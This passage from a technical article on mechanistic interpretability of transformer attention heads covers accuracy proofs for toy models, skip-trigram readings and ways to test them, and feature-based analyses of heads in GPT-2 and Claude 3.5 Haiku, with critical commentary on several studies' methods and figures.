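To prove that this works, the researchers wrote procedures that compute a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights. The simplest runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences. This gives the exact accuracy but doesn't explain how the model works, and the computation grows quickly with sequence length. The next procedure uses the path expansion and checks only sequences with at most three different integers: the largest, the last, and one other. Because the head's output is a weighted average over sources, the researchers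 could prove that if the model is right on all the relevant simple sequences, it is also right on sequences that mix them. This guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy with about four million times less computation.

Shorter proofs rely on an interpretation of the QK matrix. Since attention rises with the integer, whatever the last token is, a procedure can treat all integers well below the maximum as one group. It then assumes the worst case for the group, combining the most attention that any member could draw with the most harmful output that any member could have, even if these belong to different integers. If the right answer still has the highest score, the model is correct on every sequence of that kind. Otherwise the procedure counts them all as wrong. This lowered the guaranteed accuracy to 70.2%, although the models' actual accuracy did not change.

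The remaining QK entries then become expensive. Gross and colleagues replaced the matrix with its leading directions and had to show that what was left could not change where the head attends. Because softmax ignores row constants, they only needed to limit the difference between two leftover entries in the same row. One step between integers changes the undivided score by about 7, so the real leftover differences, at most about 2, are harmless. But measuring them exactly requires multiplying out the full table, which is the work that the summary was supposed to avoid. Cheaper methods gave these limits:

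| How the limit is obtained | Largest possible difference | Equivalent steps between integers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplying out the table | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Largest singular value of the leftover matrix | 11.8 | 1.7 |
| Largest singular values of its four factors | 46.8 | 6.7 |
| Frobenius norms of its four factors | 2,670 | 380 |

The last limit is useless, because the integers are at most 63 steps apart. The limits grow because each one is calculated as if the errors in the four factors lined up in the worst possible way. A better method limits the differences within each row of one factor, then adds up these limits, weighted by the sizes of the entries in the other factor. In the model that the researchers examined most closely, this reduced the limit to 5.7. With methods of this kind, the guarantee was 67.5%, close to the 70.2% for the full table. It was 28.4% with singular values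 alone, and 31.6% with the version of the row method that needs the least computation, which never multiplies the factors together. Proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for models whose QK matrix was closer to a single direction.

The leftover factors look almost like noise. When the researchers replaced the factors' entries with random numbers from the same distribution, the largest difference in a row was about 1.3, compared with 1.85 in the real model. They suspect that the extra errors involve large integers, where the runner-up tends to be further behind and mistakes in attention matter less.

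They found no comparable shortcut for the OV matrix. "It copies" accurately describes what the matrix does, but proving how well it copies still required multiplying the matrix out in full.

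## Testing a reading on text

Gross and colleagues could prove guarantees for every possible input because their models read only four integers at a time. Nobody can do that for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so the practical way to check a reading is to compare it with what the head does on a sample of text. A list of skip-trigrams is precise enough to test this way. Wherever a listed source comes before its listed destination, the head should raise the logit of the listed output.

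### A test procedure

1. Write down the skip-trigrams and decide in advance what counts as the effect. For example, the head must raise the output's logit by at least 0.5 relative to the vocabulary average.
2. Take text that played no part in choosing the list. At each position, predict the effect if a listed pattern is present, and compare the prediction with what the head adds to the logits.
3. Swap the source token for a different one, then do the same with the destination, and check that the effect changes as the QK and OV tables imply.
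4. Remove the head and measure how much worse the model predicts the text. Then put back only the listed skip-trigrams and measure how much of the loss they recover.
5. Collect the positions where a listed pattern is present but the effect is missing, and look for what they have in common.

Step 2 gives two scores. Precision $P$ is the share of predicted effects that occur, and recall $R$ is the share of actual effects that the list predicted. The F1 score combines them:

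$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the list contains only "keep … in → mind", which matches 40 positions. The head raises "mind" at 50 positions, including 30 of those 40. Precision is then 0.75, recall 0.60 and F1 0.67. We can catch the 20 missed cases by adding skip-trigrams such as "bear … in → mind". The 10 false predictions are harder to fix. If they come from texts where "castle" draws attention away from "keep", no additional skip-trigram will remove them.

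Precision also depends on how common the effect is in the sample. Suppose a list catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly predicts the effect at 10% of other positions. Its precision is 0.89 if the effect occurs at half of the sampled positions, but only 0.07 if it occurs at 1% of them.

In step 3, we have to compare the result with what the tables predict, not with correct English. Replacing "in" with "at" in the toy head's example text changes the rise in "mind" from 1.69 to 1.76, although "keep at mind" is not a phrase. The reading passes this test because the tables contain that bug. Replacing a token is safer than deleting it, because deleting it changes the position of every later token.

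When we remove a head by setting its output to zero, the result can depend on a constant that doesn't affect predictions. Consider a toy model with a head whose OV entries for "mind" are 2 from "keep" and 0 from each of two other tokens. An equivalent model has entries of 7, 5 and 5, and its direct path contributes 5 less to "mind". In a text without "keep", setting the head's output to zero leaves the logit for "mind" unchanged in the first model but lowers it by 5 in the second. Replacing the head's output with its average over the sample gives the same result in both models.

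Removing a head from a one-layer model doesn't affect the other heads, because they all read the embeddings directly. In a deeper model, the removal can change what the remaining heads do. Redwood Research reports that when its researchers removed the group of heads they thought were mainly responsible for the indirect-object task, the model still did the task surprisingly well. Other heads had changed their behaviour to compensate. A small drop in performance after removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head was doing nothing.

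Passing all five steps does not prove that a reading is right. Redwood's causal scrubbing algorithm automatically derives many tests from a proposed explanation, and Redwood says it can reject explanations but not confirm them.

### Rules for 14,400 features

Friedman and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, on GPT-2 small. Their rules predict features of a head's output, which they found using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They trained one on the output of each of the model's 144 heads, using 2 billion tokens of web text, and each learned 2,048 features. They sampled 100 features per head, or 14,400 in all.

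The head's inputs also become features, 24,576 of them, from an existing autoencoder. A rule pairs a source feature with a destination feature. Its attention score measures how strongly the destination attends to the source, and its value score measures how much the source promotes the output feature. This gives about 604 million possible pairs per head. For each output feature, the researchers therefore kept the 100 sources with the highest value scores and, for each source, the 100 destinations with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs in two ways:

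- The weight-based ranking multiplies the attention score by the value score.
- The gradient-based ranking attaches a multiplier to each pair's attention score. It measures how fast the output feature's activation would change if the multiplier moved away from 1, averaged over a small set of training texts.

A list of rules predicts that the output feature is active if at least one rule matches, so adding a rule cannot lower recall. For each feature, the test set has 50 texts drawn from those that activate it most strongly and 50 random texts in which it is inactive.

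The predictions improved as the list grew, and the researchers conclude that about 100 rules describe a majority of features well. With short lists, the gradient-based ranking had higher recall than the weight-based one but lower precision. F1 tended to fall from the early layers to the later ones, which also needed more rules. The researchers suggest that poor input features could be the cause. They plotted these results without stating the values, and they didn't define what score makes a description good.

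Predicting when the feature is active is easier on this test than on ordinary text. Random negative examples seldom look like the positive ones, so a rule that ignores exceptions is rarely wrong on them. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this, and the earlier calculation shows how far precision could fall when the feature is rare. They also count precision as 1 when a list predicts nothing, which helps short lists and may explain part of the weight-based ranking's advantage in precision, since that ranking misses more cases. The test doesn't check whether a rule predicts how active the feature is. The texts are also only 64 tokens long, so the test includes no sources hundreds of tokens back.

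The rules themselves are also flawed, because a rule counts only if its attention score is positive, and the sign of that score depends on a constant that softmax cancels. Choosing 100 destinations per source also means comparing scores between destinations, the same mistake as in the 2021 listings.

### Ranking by weights or by data

The gradient-based ranking uses text to discount rules that never apply. For a pair at destination $i$ and source $j$, the gradient on a single text is

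$$A_{ij}\,(v_j - \bar v)\, s_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the pair's contribution to the attention score, $v_j$ is the source's effect on the output at full attention, and $\bar v$ is the attention-weighted average of these effects over all sources. This assumes that the output feature is active. If the two features never occur together, the gradient is zero. A source counts in favour of the output only if its effect is above the average, so the measure accounts for competition between sources.

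However, a rule that already has nearly all the attention can rank low by gradient even if the head depends on it. In the toy head, the gradient for "keep … in → mind" is $0.844 \times (2 - 1.69) \times 3 \approx 0.79$. If the attention score doubles to 6, "keep" gets almost all of the attention, so $\bar v$ is nearly as large as $v_j$ and the gradient falls to 0.11. But the head now raises "mind" by 1.98 instead of 1.69, and the weight-based product correctly increases from 6 to 12.

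The published examples show the opposite weakness in ranking by weights. The first-layer feature for "If … then" has "Both" as its second-strongest source, and two of the top three destinations for "Both" are labeled "pos69" and "pos81". These apparently represent positions 69 and 81, which don't exist in a text of 64 tokens. Another first-layer feature responds to texts about cars. Its nine top pairs combine " vehicle", " vehicles" and " truck" with destinations such as " sober", " cruise" and " seat". But its three example texts end in "stopping", "hon" and "ilot" (the last piece of "Autopilot"), and none of them contains any of the listed destination words. Rules further down the list may well cover these texts, but a reader who stopped after nine would identify the topic correctly and miss the rules that apply.

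Weights alone can give a very coherent list. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) examines a model with a bilinear MLP, which multiplies two linear functions of its input instead of applying the usual nonlinear function. Of one head's 100 largest weights for outputting a quotation mark, 99 were for a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" followed by a comma or a colon. This is good evidence that the head learned the pattern. Still, the search started from a single output token, and a coherent list doesn't show how much of the head's activity it covers.

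In GPT-2, even the weight-based ranking depends on text, because it uses features that autoencoders learned from web pages. Training the autoencoders on different text could have produced different features and therefore different rules.

### Patterns that occur without their effect

Friedman and colleagues also looked for systematic failures of their skip-gram rules. In one kind, which they call an absence rule, a distractor source draws attention away from the expected source and doesn't promote the output. To find distractors, they took each output feature's strongest source and destination, then searched the weights for another source with a higher attention score from the same destination and a negative value score.

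One first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses and matches the rule "://" … "com". It is active in the address of a CNBC video page but not in "http://twitter.com". From "com", the attention score is 0.079 for "://" and 0.097 for "twitter". The model multiplies each score by the activations of both features, which can magnify this small difference. If those activations multiplied to 100, "twitter" would get about six times as much attention as "://" (ignoring the usual divisor). The value score is 0.119 for "://" but only −0.007 for "twitter", so the feature is inactive in the Twitter address almost entirely because the head attends to "twitter" instead of "://".

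The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many features have such a distractor. The share is over a quarter in the abstract and over a third in the introduction, both apparently for the first layer, but a majority in the results section. The appendix plots the share for each layer without stating values, and it rises with depth, so "a majority" probably refers to all layers together. For the first layer, it is safe to conclude that the share exceeds a quarter.

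This count measures what could happen rather than what usually happens. With 24,576 candidate sources, finding one that scores higher and has a slightly negative value isn't surprising, and most examples with a given pattern didn't contain the distractor. But because the search requires a negative value score, it misses distractors with an empty OV column, like "castle" in the toy head.

The natural examples that contained a distractor had lower average activations than those without one. To test whether the distractor caused this, the researchers added one or more copies of the distracting word to the beginning of texts that matched a first-layer rule. The average activation fell further with each copy. This is better evidence than the weights alone, but the paper reports no comparison with unrelated words. Any added word takes some attention and moves the rest of the text to later positions,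 so part of the fall could have occurred with any word.

Counting rules depend on how often a pattern occurs. In Friedman and colleagues' illustration, a text mentions several Canadian cities, and the head promotes "English" only if mentions of English-speaking cities outnumber mentions of Montreal. A single rule can't express this, since both patterns are present either way. The clearest real example is the first-layer feature for "games". The word occurs four, three, two and two times in four published texts, where the feature's highest activations are 0.79, 0.63, 0.58 and 0.51. The trend fits a head that counts, but four texts taken from the feature's strongest examples can't establish that the head counts. This feature also only adds up copies of one word, rather than weighing two patterns against each other. The researchers found just a few counting rules and don't estimate how common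 they are.

### Replacing attention with programs

To replace a head with a reading of it, as in step 4, we need a version of the reading that can run inside the model. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, used Python programs. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of where a head attends in TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and asked it to write a program that computes the attention weights from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads in four models, for about $150 in total.

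They scored each program by its overlap with the real attention weights, dividing the sum of the smaller weight at each position by the sum of the larger. In the toy head's example text, a program that puts all the attention from "in" on "keep" scores $0.844 / (1 + 0.114 + 0.042) \approx 0.73$. On unseen stories, the best program for each head scored 69% on average in GPT-2 small and 79% in Llama-3B. The best program was usually one Claude had written for a different head, as it was for 95.8% of GPT-2's heads. Many heads evidently have similar attention patterns, and a substantial share of GPT-2's attend mainly to the first token. A high score for such a head may show only that the program puts its attention on the first token by default.

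The researchers then replaced the attention weights of the best-fitting heads with the programs' weights, leaving the OV side unchanged. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Setting the same heads' outputs to zero increased perplexity more in GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every fraction of heads tested. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it made no difference until about a quarter of the heads were zeroed.

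Comparing programs with removed heads is even more important on question-answering benchmarks. Replacing 30 to 40% of the models' attention patterns with programs didn't significantly reduce accuracy. But removing the heads worked almost as well until about half of them were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Up to those points, we can't use accuracy to tell a correct program from no head at all, so it doesn't show that the programs work well beyond simple stories.

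Setting outputs to zero probably also makes the programs look somewhat better than they are in GPT-2. Zeroing a head's output removes the constant vector that comes from its value bias, while a program whose weights sum to one preserves that vector, however badly it predicts attention. This can't be the whole explanation, though. When Hayes and colleagues gave heads programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose by over 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads, far more than when they removed the heads, so attending to the wrong tokens can evidently do more harm than adding nothing.

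### What we know about one-layer language models

None of these experiments measures how well bigrams and skip-trigrams describe a one-layer attention-only model trained on ordinary language. The closest to a direct answer comes from REMIX, a month-long research programme that Redwood Research ran in the winter of 2022–23. Some participants investigated the question, and Shlegeris summarised their findings as showing that the description fits "somewhat but not excellently".

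This is very weak evidence. Shlegeris gave no score, model details or account of the method, and said only that a clearer write-up might follow. His verdict is as consistent with an F1 of 0.6 as with one of 0.9. It also doesn't identify the cause of the errors, which could be competition between sources, the effects of position, or a list that was too short. A useful measurement would need a stated rule for assigning attention weights. With the weights from the real run, the path expansion is exact, so the description fits perfectly by construction. A more informative test would give each source-destination pair one fixed weight in every text and measure how much worse the predictions become.

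Two other pieces of evidence are about as informal. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* speculated that thinking of one-layer models as sets of skip-trigrams had misled Anthropic's researchers in their May 2023 note, which they corrected two months later. If so, the habit can mislead experts about toy models, but this doesn't show how large the error is in a language model. More encouragingly, researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread trained a replacement for an attention layer, with a penalty that encourages each independent skip-trigram to have its own head. Some of the new heads implemented specific skip-trigrams, though the researchers called their results "somewhat messy".

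### Does a reading need data?

Shlegeris's counterexample led him to doubt that researchers can understand a network's weights without considering the kind of text it processes. He thinks interpretability should accept this dependence instead of trying to avoid it.

Olah, in his reply, agreed that researchers should use data, much as a programmer who is trying to understand unfamiliar software watches it run. His worry is about explanations that hold only on the data used to find them. He wants to know whether models will be safe in situations they haven't met before, and an explanation that fails there could give false confidence. He gave an example from his early days at Anthropic. He had studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and a partial explanation began to emerge. When he went back to the full range of training text, the components he had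 identified were often mainly doing other things. (He described this as a casual investigation.)

His alternative is a "global" account that one can apply to a particular distribution. In his protein analogy, this means combining the table of affinities with a list of which proteins are present together. In the toy head, "in" gives "castle" a higher score than "keep". We can derive the rule "keep … in → mind" from these scores for a set of business letters. The same scores show that the rule mostly fails for a guidebook to castles, which we couldn't tell from a rule derived from the letters alone.

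The evidence supports Shlegeris's view that weights are hard to read without data. The large entry from "IN" to "utions" has almost no effect on real predictions, and the rules for positions 69 and 81 can't apply to a 64-token text. We need to know something about the inputs before we can discard either. But Gross and colleagues' proofs count against a strong version of his view, because they didn't require a sample of inputs.

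The web-address feature supports Olah's view. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate it most would conclude that it responds to the ends of web addresses in general, because "twitter" is missing from those examples. Friedman and colleagues found the "twitter" exception by searching the weights for competitors, then confirmed it in text. They would probably not have suspected it from the examples alone.

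Binding a whole table to a distribution is harder than the protein analogy suggests. Attention depends on all the source tokens in a text, and a long text nearly always contains a new combination of them, so knowing which pairs of tokens occur together isn't enough. The simplest way to combine the table with the data is then to run the model. Nobody has yet shown that a summary bound to one kind of text, and then bound again to another, predicts a language model's heads better than starting again with new examples.

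The combination is practical for a single skip-trigram. We can quickly compute the full row of scores for "in" and list every source that outscores "keep", including any that never appeared in the original sample. We can then insert the likelier competitors into texts that contain "keep … in", using unrelated words as a control, and see which competitors stop the head from raising "mind".

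## Reading heads in deeper models

In a one-layer model, the tokens and their positions determine everything a head can read. From the second layer on, each position also contains what earlier heads and MLP layers wrote there:

$$x_j = W_E t_j + \sum_c o_{c,j}$$

Here $o_{c,j}$ is the output of an earlier component $c$ at position $j$. The attention score is still $x_i^T W_{QK} x_j$, but multiplying it out now gives one term for each pairing of a destination part with a source part. Leaving out the position vector, each position in the last layer of GPT-2 small holds the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of 132 heads and 11 MLP layers. These 144 parts give 20,736 terms, and the expanded QK matrix covers only one of them.

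Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". A token table could explain this only by a high score from "Aunt" to "Sally", and it would need similar entries for every other pair of title and name. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a two-step mechanism. Early heads attend from "Sally" to the "Aunt" just before it and write at Sally's position that this is the name of an aunt. Later heads use that information to attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copy the name. Researchers call this induction, and it can work for pairs of words that the model has never seen together.

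*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) proposed projecting the weights of every layer onto the vocabulary anyway. This assumes that the residual stream represents information in much the same way at every layer as in the embeddings. The method needs no input text and gives readable lists of tokens for some heads, but it can't list a property such as "name of an aunt", because that isn't a token. Later work has mostly used features instead of tokens.

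### From tokens to features

Let $d_f$ be the direction of feature $f$ and $a_{f,i}$ its activation at position $i$. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the residual stream as

$$x_i = \sum_f a_{f,i}\, d_f + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is a bias that is the same at every position and $e_i$ is the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The attention score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \sum_g a_{f,i}\; a_{g,j}\; \big(d_f^T W_{QK}\, d_g\big) + \text{terms with } b \text{ and } e$$

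The numbers in brackets form a table with a row for each query-side feature and a column for each key-side feature. This table would be the expanded QK matrix if the features were tokens, with their embeddings as directions and an activation of 1 for whichever token is present. On the OV side, $d_t^T W_{OV}\, d_s$ measures how strongly the head turns source feature $s$ into target feature $t$. Multiplying this value by both activations and the attention weight gives the head's contribution to the link between the two features on a particular text.

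For a chosen head, source and destination, Kamath and colleagues sort the terms of the score by size and read the labels of their features. If we ignore normalisation and position, softmax cancels the terms that combine a query-side feature with the key-side bias, as with GPT-2's biases. The query-side bias still affects attention. In the "Aunt" example, it interacts with features for names in general, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the destination.

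Several pairs of query and key features often contribute to the same attention score. In a text about "Aunt Mary Sue", a query feature for "Mary" at the second "Mary" matches a key feature for "token after Mary" at "Sue". Query and key features for names of aunts and uncles also match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt", are weak. A skip-trigram specifies one source and one destination, but here at least two independent feature matches make the head attend from one to the other.

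To test the explanation of the "Sally" prompt, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from what the relevant heads used to compute attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to change roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

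One pair of mechanisms would be hard to express with tokens. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model uses two groups of heads, called concordance heads and discordance heads, that attend from the colour to "banana". "Yellow" raises the attention score for "banana" in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, while "red" does the opposite. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side decreased attention to "banana" in the concordance heads, increased it in the discordance heads, and changed the answer from "yes" to "no". The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. Computing them requires neither tokens nor features, so researchers can use them at any depth.

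Unlike a general table, a list of terms for one text uses the real activations and includes only features that are present. But it explains only that text, and it explains the attention score rather than the attention weight. Kamath and colleagues can compute the same list for every competing source, but they have no automatic way to find which ones matter.

### The feature table has the old problems

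The size of a table that covers all texts is again quadratic, this time in the number of features. *Attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* uses a dictionary of about 16,000 features, which gives each head about 260 million feature pairs. Luger and colleagues use a dictionary of 10 million features in their HeadVis tool, which gives each head 100 trillion possible pairs, 40,000 times as many as in the original token table.

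Two further difficulties make the largest entries misleading. A token is either present or absent, but a feature can be weakly or strongly active, and the table doesn't record its typical strength. Some pairs also never occur together in the right order. The invented example below shows both effects:

| Feature pair | Table entry | Typical activations | Score when both are active | How often both are active | Average contribution |
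| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 4 and 5 | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.005 |
| C | 4 | 4 and 5 | 80 | never | 0 |

Sorting by table entry puts the pairs in the order C, B, A. Sorting by average contribution reverses it.

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes a way to shrink the table and account for typical activations. The researchers applied it to three layers of GPT-2 small in two stages:

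1. They trained one dictionary of 2,400 features for queries and another for keys. The dictionaries had to reproduce the attention weights, with no requirement to reproduce everything in the residual stream. They could therefore ignore differences between low scores that softmax turns into almost nothing, and also any constant added to a row.
2. They multiplied the two dictionaries out into a table for all twelve heads, with about 69 million entries, and trained a mask over it. The mask had to remove as many entries as possible while the remaining ones, multiplied by the real activations, still gave the right attention weights.

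Only 14 to 20 features per dictionary were active at a time, and the mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 entries, less than 0.1% of the table. That percentage makes the method look more selective than it is, because 80 to 95% of the features had stopped activating during training. In layer 6 (counting from 0), 157 query features and 256 key features were still in use, so only about 480,000 of the 69 million entries paired a query feature and a key feature that were both in use. The mask still removed at least 80% of those entries. Replacing the real attention patterns with the reconstructed ones hardly affected the model's predictions, but setting the patterns to zero did little harm either.

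Some surviving pairs make sense. One feature for months attends to a feature for numbers, which could be days in a date. In a head known for copying names, one query feature responds to prepositions and conjunctions, and another responds to titles that a name should follow. Both attend to the same feature for names, but the head attends to names more strongly for some query features than for others. The researchers suggest that copying names may be several tasks divided among heads, which would explain why GPT-2 has several name-copying heads that otherwise seem redundant. Another query feature is active on a large share of tokens and makes several heads attend to the start token, so it may turn heads off.

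The mask is trained on real text, so it also removes pairs that never occur together. But many of the remaining features and pairs were still hard to understand. The method also has to build the full table before pruning it, which the researchers doubt will stay practical with much larger dictionaries. A kept pair shows only that it is needed to reproduce the head's attention weights on the training text, not which other sources it competes with.

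*Circuit Tracing* (2025), a study of the features of MLP layers, uses a correction for pairs that never occur together that requires less computation. It found that many weights between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active together. Its correction, called expected residual attribution, multiplies each weight by a statistic of the two features' joint activity, so a pair that never occurs together gets a corrected weight of zero. The paper also tried a version that gives more weight to texts where the target feature is strongly active. The last column of the invented table applies the same idea to query-key pairs. For attention, one would count a pair only when the key-side feature comes first or both are at the same position, and subtract whatever is constant across a row.

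Correcting the weights doesn't make the table small enough to read. The Transformer Circuits Thread study of interference weights measured each weight's effect on the predictions more precisely, with results similar to those of the 2025 correction. In its one-layer model, removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07 and still left about 50 million weights, compared with the model's original 2.9 million parameters. Nearly half of a random sample of weights improved the predictions at least slightly on average. The researchers therefore doubt that a better ranking will help much, and they think looking for different units is more promising.

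### Replacement heads and features that span heads

In their 2025 update, Jermyn and colleagues tried to find such units for attention. Their first approach was to train a layer with many more heads to imitate an existing one, with a penalty for complicated heads. For each new head, the penalty is

$$\big(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \; \lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values.

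Two calculations show why $\beta$ has to be in this range. Suppose a head contains two unrelated skip-trigrams, each with a singular value of 1 in both matrices. The penalty is $(2 \times 2)^\beta$ if they share a head and $1 + 1 = 2$ if each has its own, so splitting them lowers the penalty whenever $\beta$ is above one half. An induction head is different, because any match should be able to trigger the copying of any token. If it has ten directions for matching and ten for copying, its penalty is $(10 \times 10)^\beta$, or about 32 when $\beta$ is 0.75. Splitting it into heads that each combine one matching direction with one copying direction would take 100 heads and raise the penalty to 100.

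Besides the skip-trigram heads, some replacement heads appeared to perform induction. Jermyn and colleagues attribute the messy results mainly to the training, which was hard to tune and to scale to many heads. If the method worked, it would remove much of the problem of interchangeable heads. Unlike the team's next method, it would also explain where the heads attend.

The next method, the multitoken transcoder, takes the model's attention patterns as given. Each feature reads a direction at the source and writes a direction at the destination, with a weighted mixture of the existing heads' attention patterns connecting the two. The researchers trained 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. Many were easy to interpret, including one that attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s.

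To test whether behaviours spread across heads, they compared this with a version in which each feature could use only one head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. This is the main evidence for attention superposition in their update, but the comparison somewhat favours the mixtures, because a single head is a special case of a mixture, and a mixture can also subtract one head's pattern from another's, which no head does by itself. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they still had no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are considered together.

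Features may even span layers. An autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders to reach the same error.

Skip-trigrams also don't seem to be a distinct kind of behaviour. A skip-trigram moves one piece of information, so its OV side needs only one dimension, while copying needs many. In a multitoken transcoder, where every feature has just one output direction, a copying behaviour should appear as a large cluster of features that share the same mixture of heads. The researchers expected many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. Instead, they found a smooth range of cluster sizes, regardless of how many clusters they chose, and got the same result with features trained on two layers. Cluster size is only an indirect measure of dimension, but the result suggests that many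 behaviours lie between a single skip-trigram and full copying.

The update also casts some doubt on reading the QK and OV tables separately. Multitoken features, which jointly learn what to move and where to move it, looked only somewhat cleaner than ordinary autoencoder features moved through the single head that carried them most. But in a second comparison, where an autoencoder supplied the features for a single-head transcoder, those features were substantially harder to interpret than the multitoken ones.

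Since multitoken transcoders borrow their attention patterns, they can't show why a head attends where it does. To study this, the team tried "QK diagonalization", which trains matched lists of query features and key features and lets each query feature interact only with its matching key feature. With 1,000 features on each side, this gives 1,000 interactions to read instead of a million.

The method failed to reproduce attention patterns accurately with a reasonably small number of active features. Around 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of its performance, and adding more didn't help. These features were often interpretable, and some matched tokens by more abstract properties than identity. One performed induction on surnames, and another on syllables that start with C or K. The team suspected that pairs of single directions are too simple to describe real attention patterns,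 and then tried features with several dimensions. This would keep the list of features short but make each feature harder to interpret.

### Three heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

With HeadVis, Luger and colleagues found that one early-layer head does three unrelated things:

- It links the two tokens of a year. The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- It links the pieces of other split words, such as "interpret" and "ability".
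- It attends from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model work out the width of a line.

The researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for its strongest token pairs and projected each set onto the directions in which it varies most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three projections. A head can combine such behaviours and keep them distinct because it can write them to different directions of the residual stream, whereas a single MLP neuron writes to only one direction. So finding several behaviours in one head doesn't by itself show that those behaviours are also spread across other heads.

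The list of feature pairs at first seemed to explain the years well. It paired "current token is 1" on the key side with the three-digit ending on the query side. But when the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the examples nor the feature pairs had revealed this limit, and the researchers don't explain it. They found it only by testing the whole range of inputs, which is like reading a full column of a token table instead of only its largest entries.

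Researchers had already studied a second head because it picks the right answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it seems to play a broader role, attending to and copying content that the model has marked as relevant. Different features are involved in different cases. For example, the multiple-choice query feature is never active together with the key feature for sentiment. Yet the head's key matrix maps many of these unrelated features close together, so a list of feature pairs would show many separate rules where there may be only one. Luger and colleagues lean towards the single-rule explanation but don't have a description precise enough to test.

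The third head, in a middle layer, often attends to places. To work out its rule, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that each named five cities and said they were all in one country, though one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with 20% expected by chance. The country token is the destination for all five cities, so comparing their scores needs no correction for row constants.

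The queries and keys are consistent with this. The researchers subtracted the average country query from each country's query and the average city key from each city's key. The average cosine similarity was then −0.47 between a country's query and the keys of its own cities, and +0.01 between a country's query and the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the relation. Because both averages were subtracted, the similarities show which pairings differ from the average, not how much attention a city gets.

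On natural text, the head's behaviour was much less clear. In one passage it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". A token table would not explain this. The largest term in the score paired an Ivory Coast feature on the query side with a Zambia feature on the key side. The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head attended from "a" to that name and wrote the Zambia features at "a", where the later head read them.

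The researchers tested this account by replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, and the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. This median is well above the value for Zambia, as the account predicts, but far below 0.87, so the mismatch between countries explains only part of the attention from "Ivory".

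HeadVis makes it easier to notice that a head has several behaviours or depends on earlier heads, but it doesn't give a complete list of either. Luger and colleagues also note that they study one source and one destination at a time, which hides any rule of the form "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B".

### Choosing the feature in advance

Lee and colleagues avoid the large table by studying one property at a time. Their contrastive covariance compares keys that match a query on the chosen property with keys that don't. An SVD of the result shows which directions the head uses for that property, and how many. In small trained heads, this recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the properties it needed to match. When two properties together had more dimensions than the head, the head mixed them and the count was wrong.

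The researchers then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and to Qwen 3 4B. In heads that pick items of a requested category from a list, each of five categories, such as fruits or animals, took up a single dimension. Each category therefore behaves much like one entry in a feature table. Swapping two items' components in this five-dimensional space moved much of the attention from one item to the other, far more than swapping random components did. But some attention did not move, so these heads must also use something else.

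Other properties need more dimensions. In one task, the model reads which objects are in which labelled boxes and must name the box that contains a particular object. Some heads find the box partly by order, for example by looking for the second box because the object came second, and partly by the object's identity. The order component had two or three dimensions and the identity component had nine or ten. Exchanging both components moved most of the attention, while exchanging only one moved less.

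The method can also measure how much of a score it has explained. The researchers split the query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder, which splits every attention score in the same way:

$$s_{ij} = s_{ij}^{\text{order}} + s_{ij}^{\text{identity}} + s_{ij}^{\text{rest}}$$

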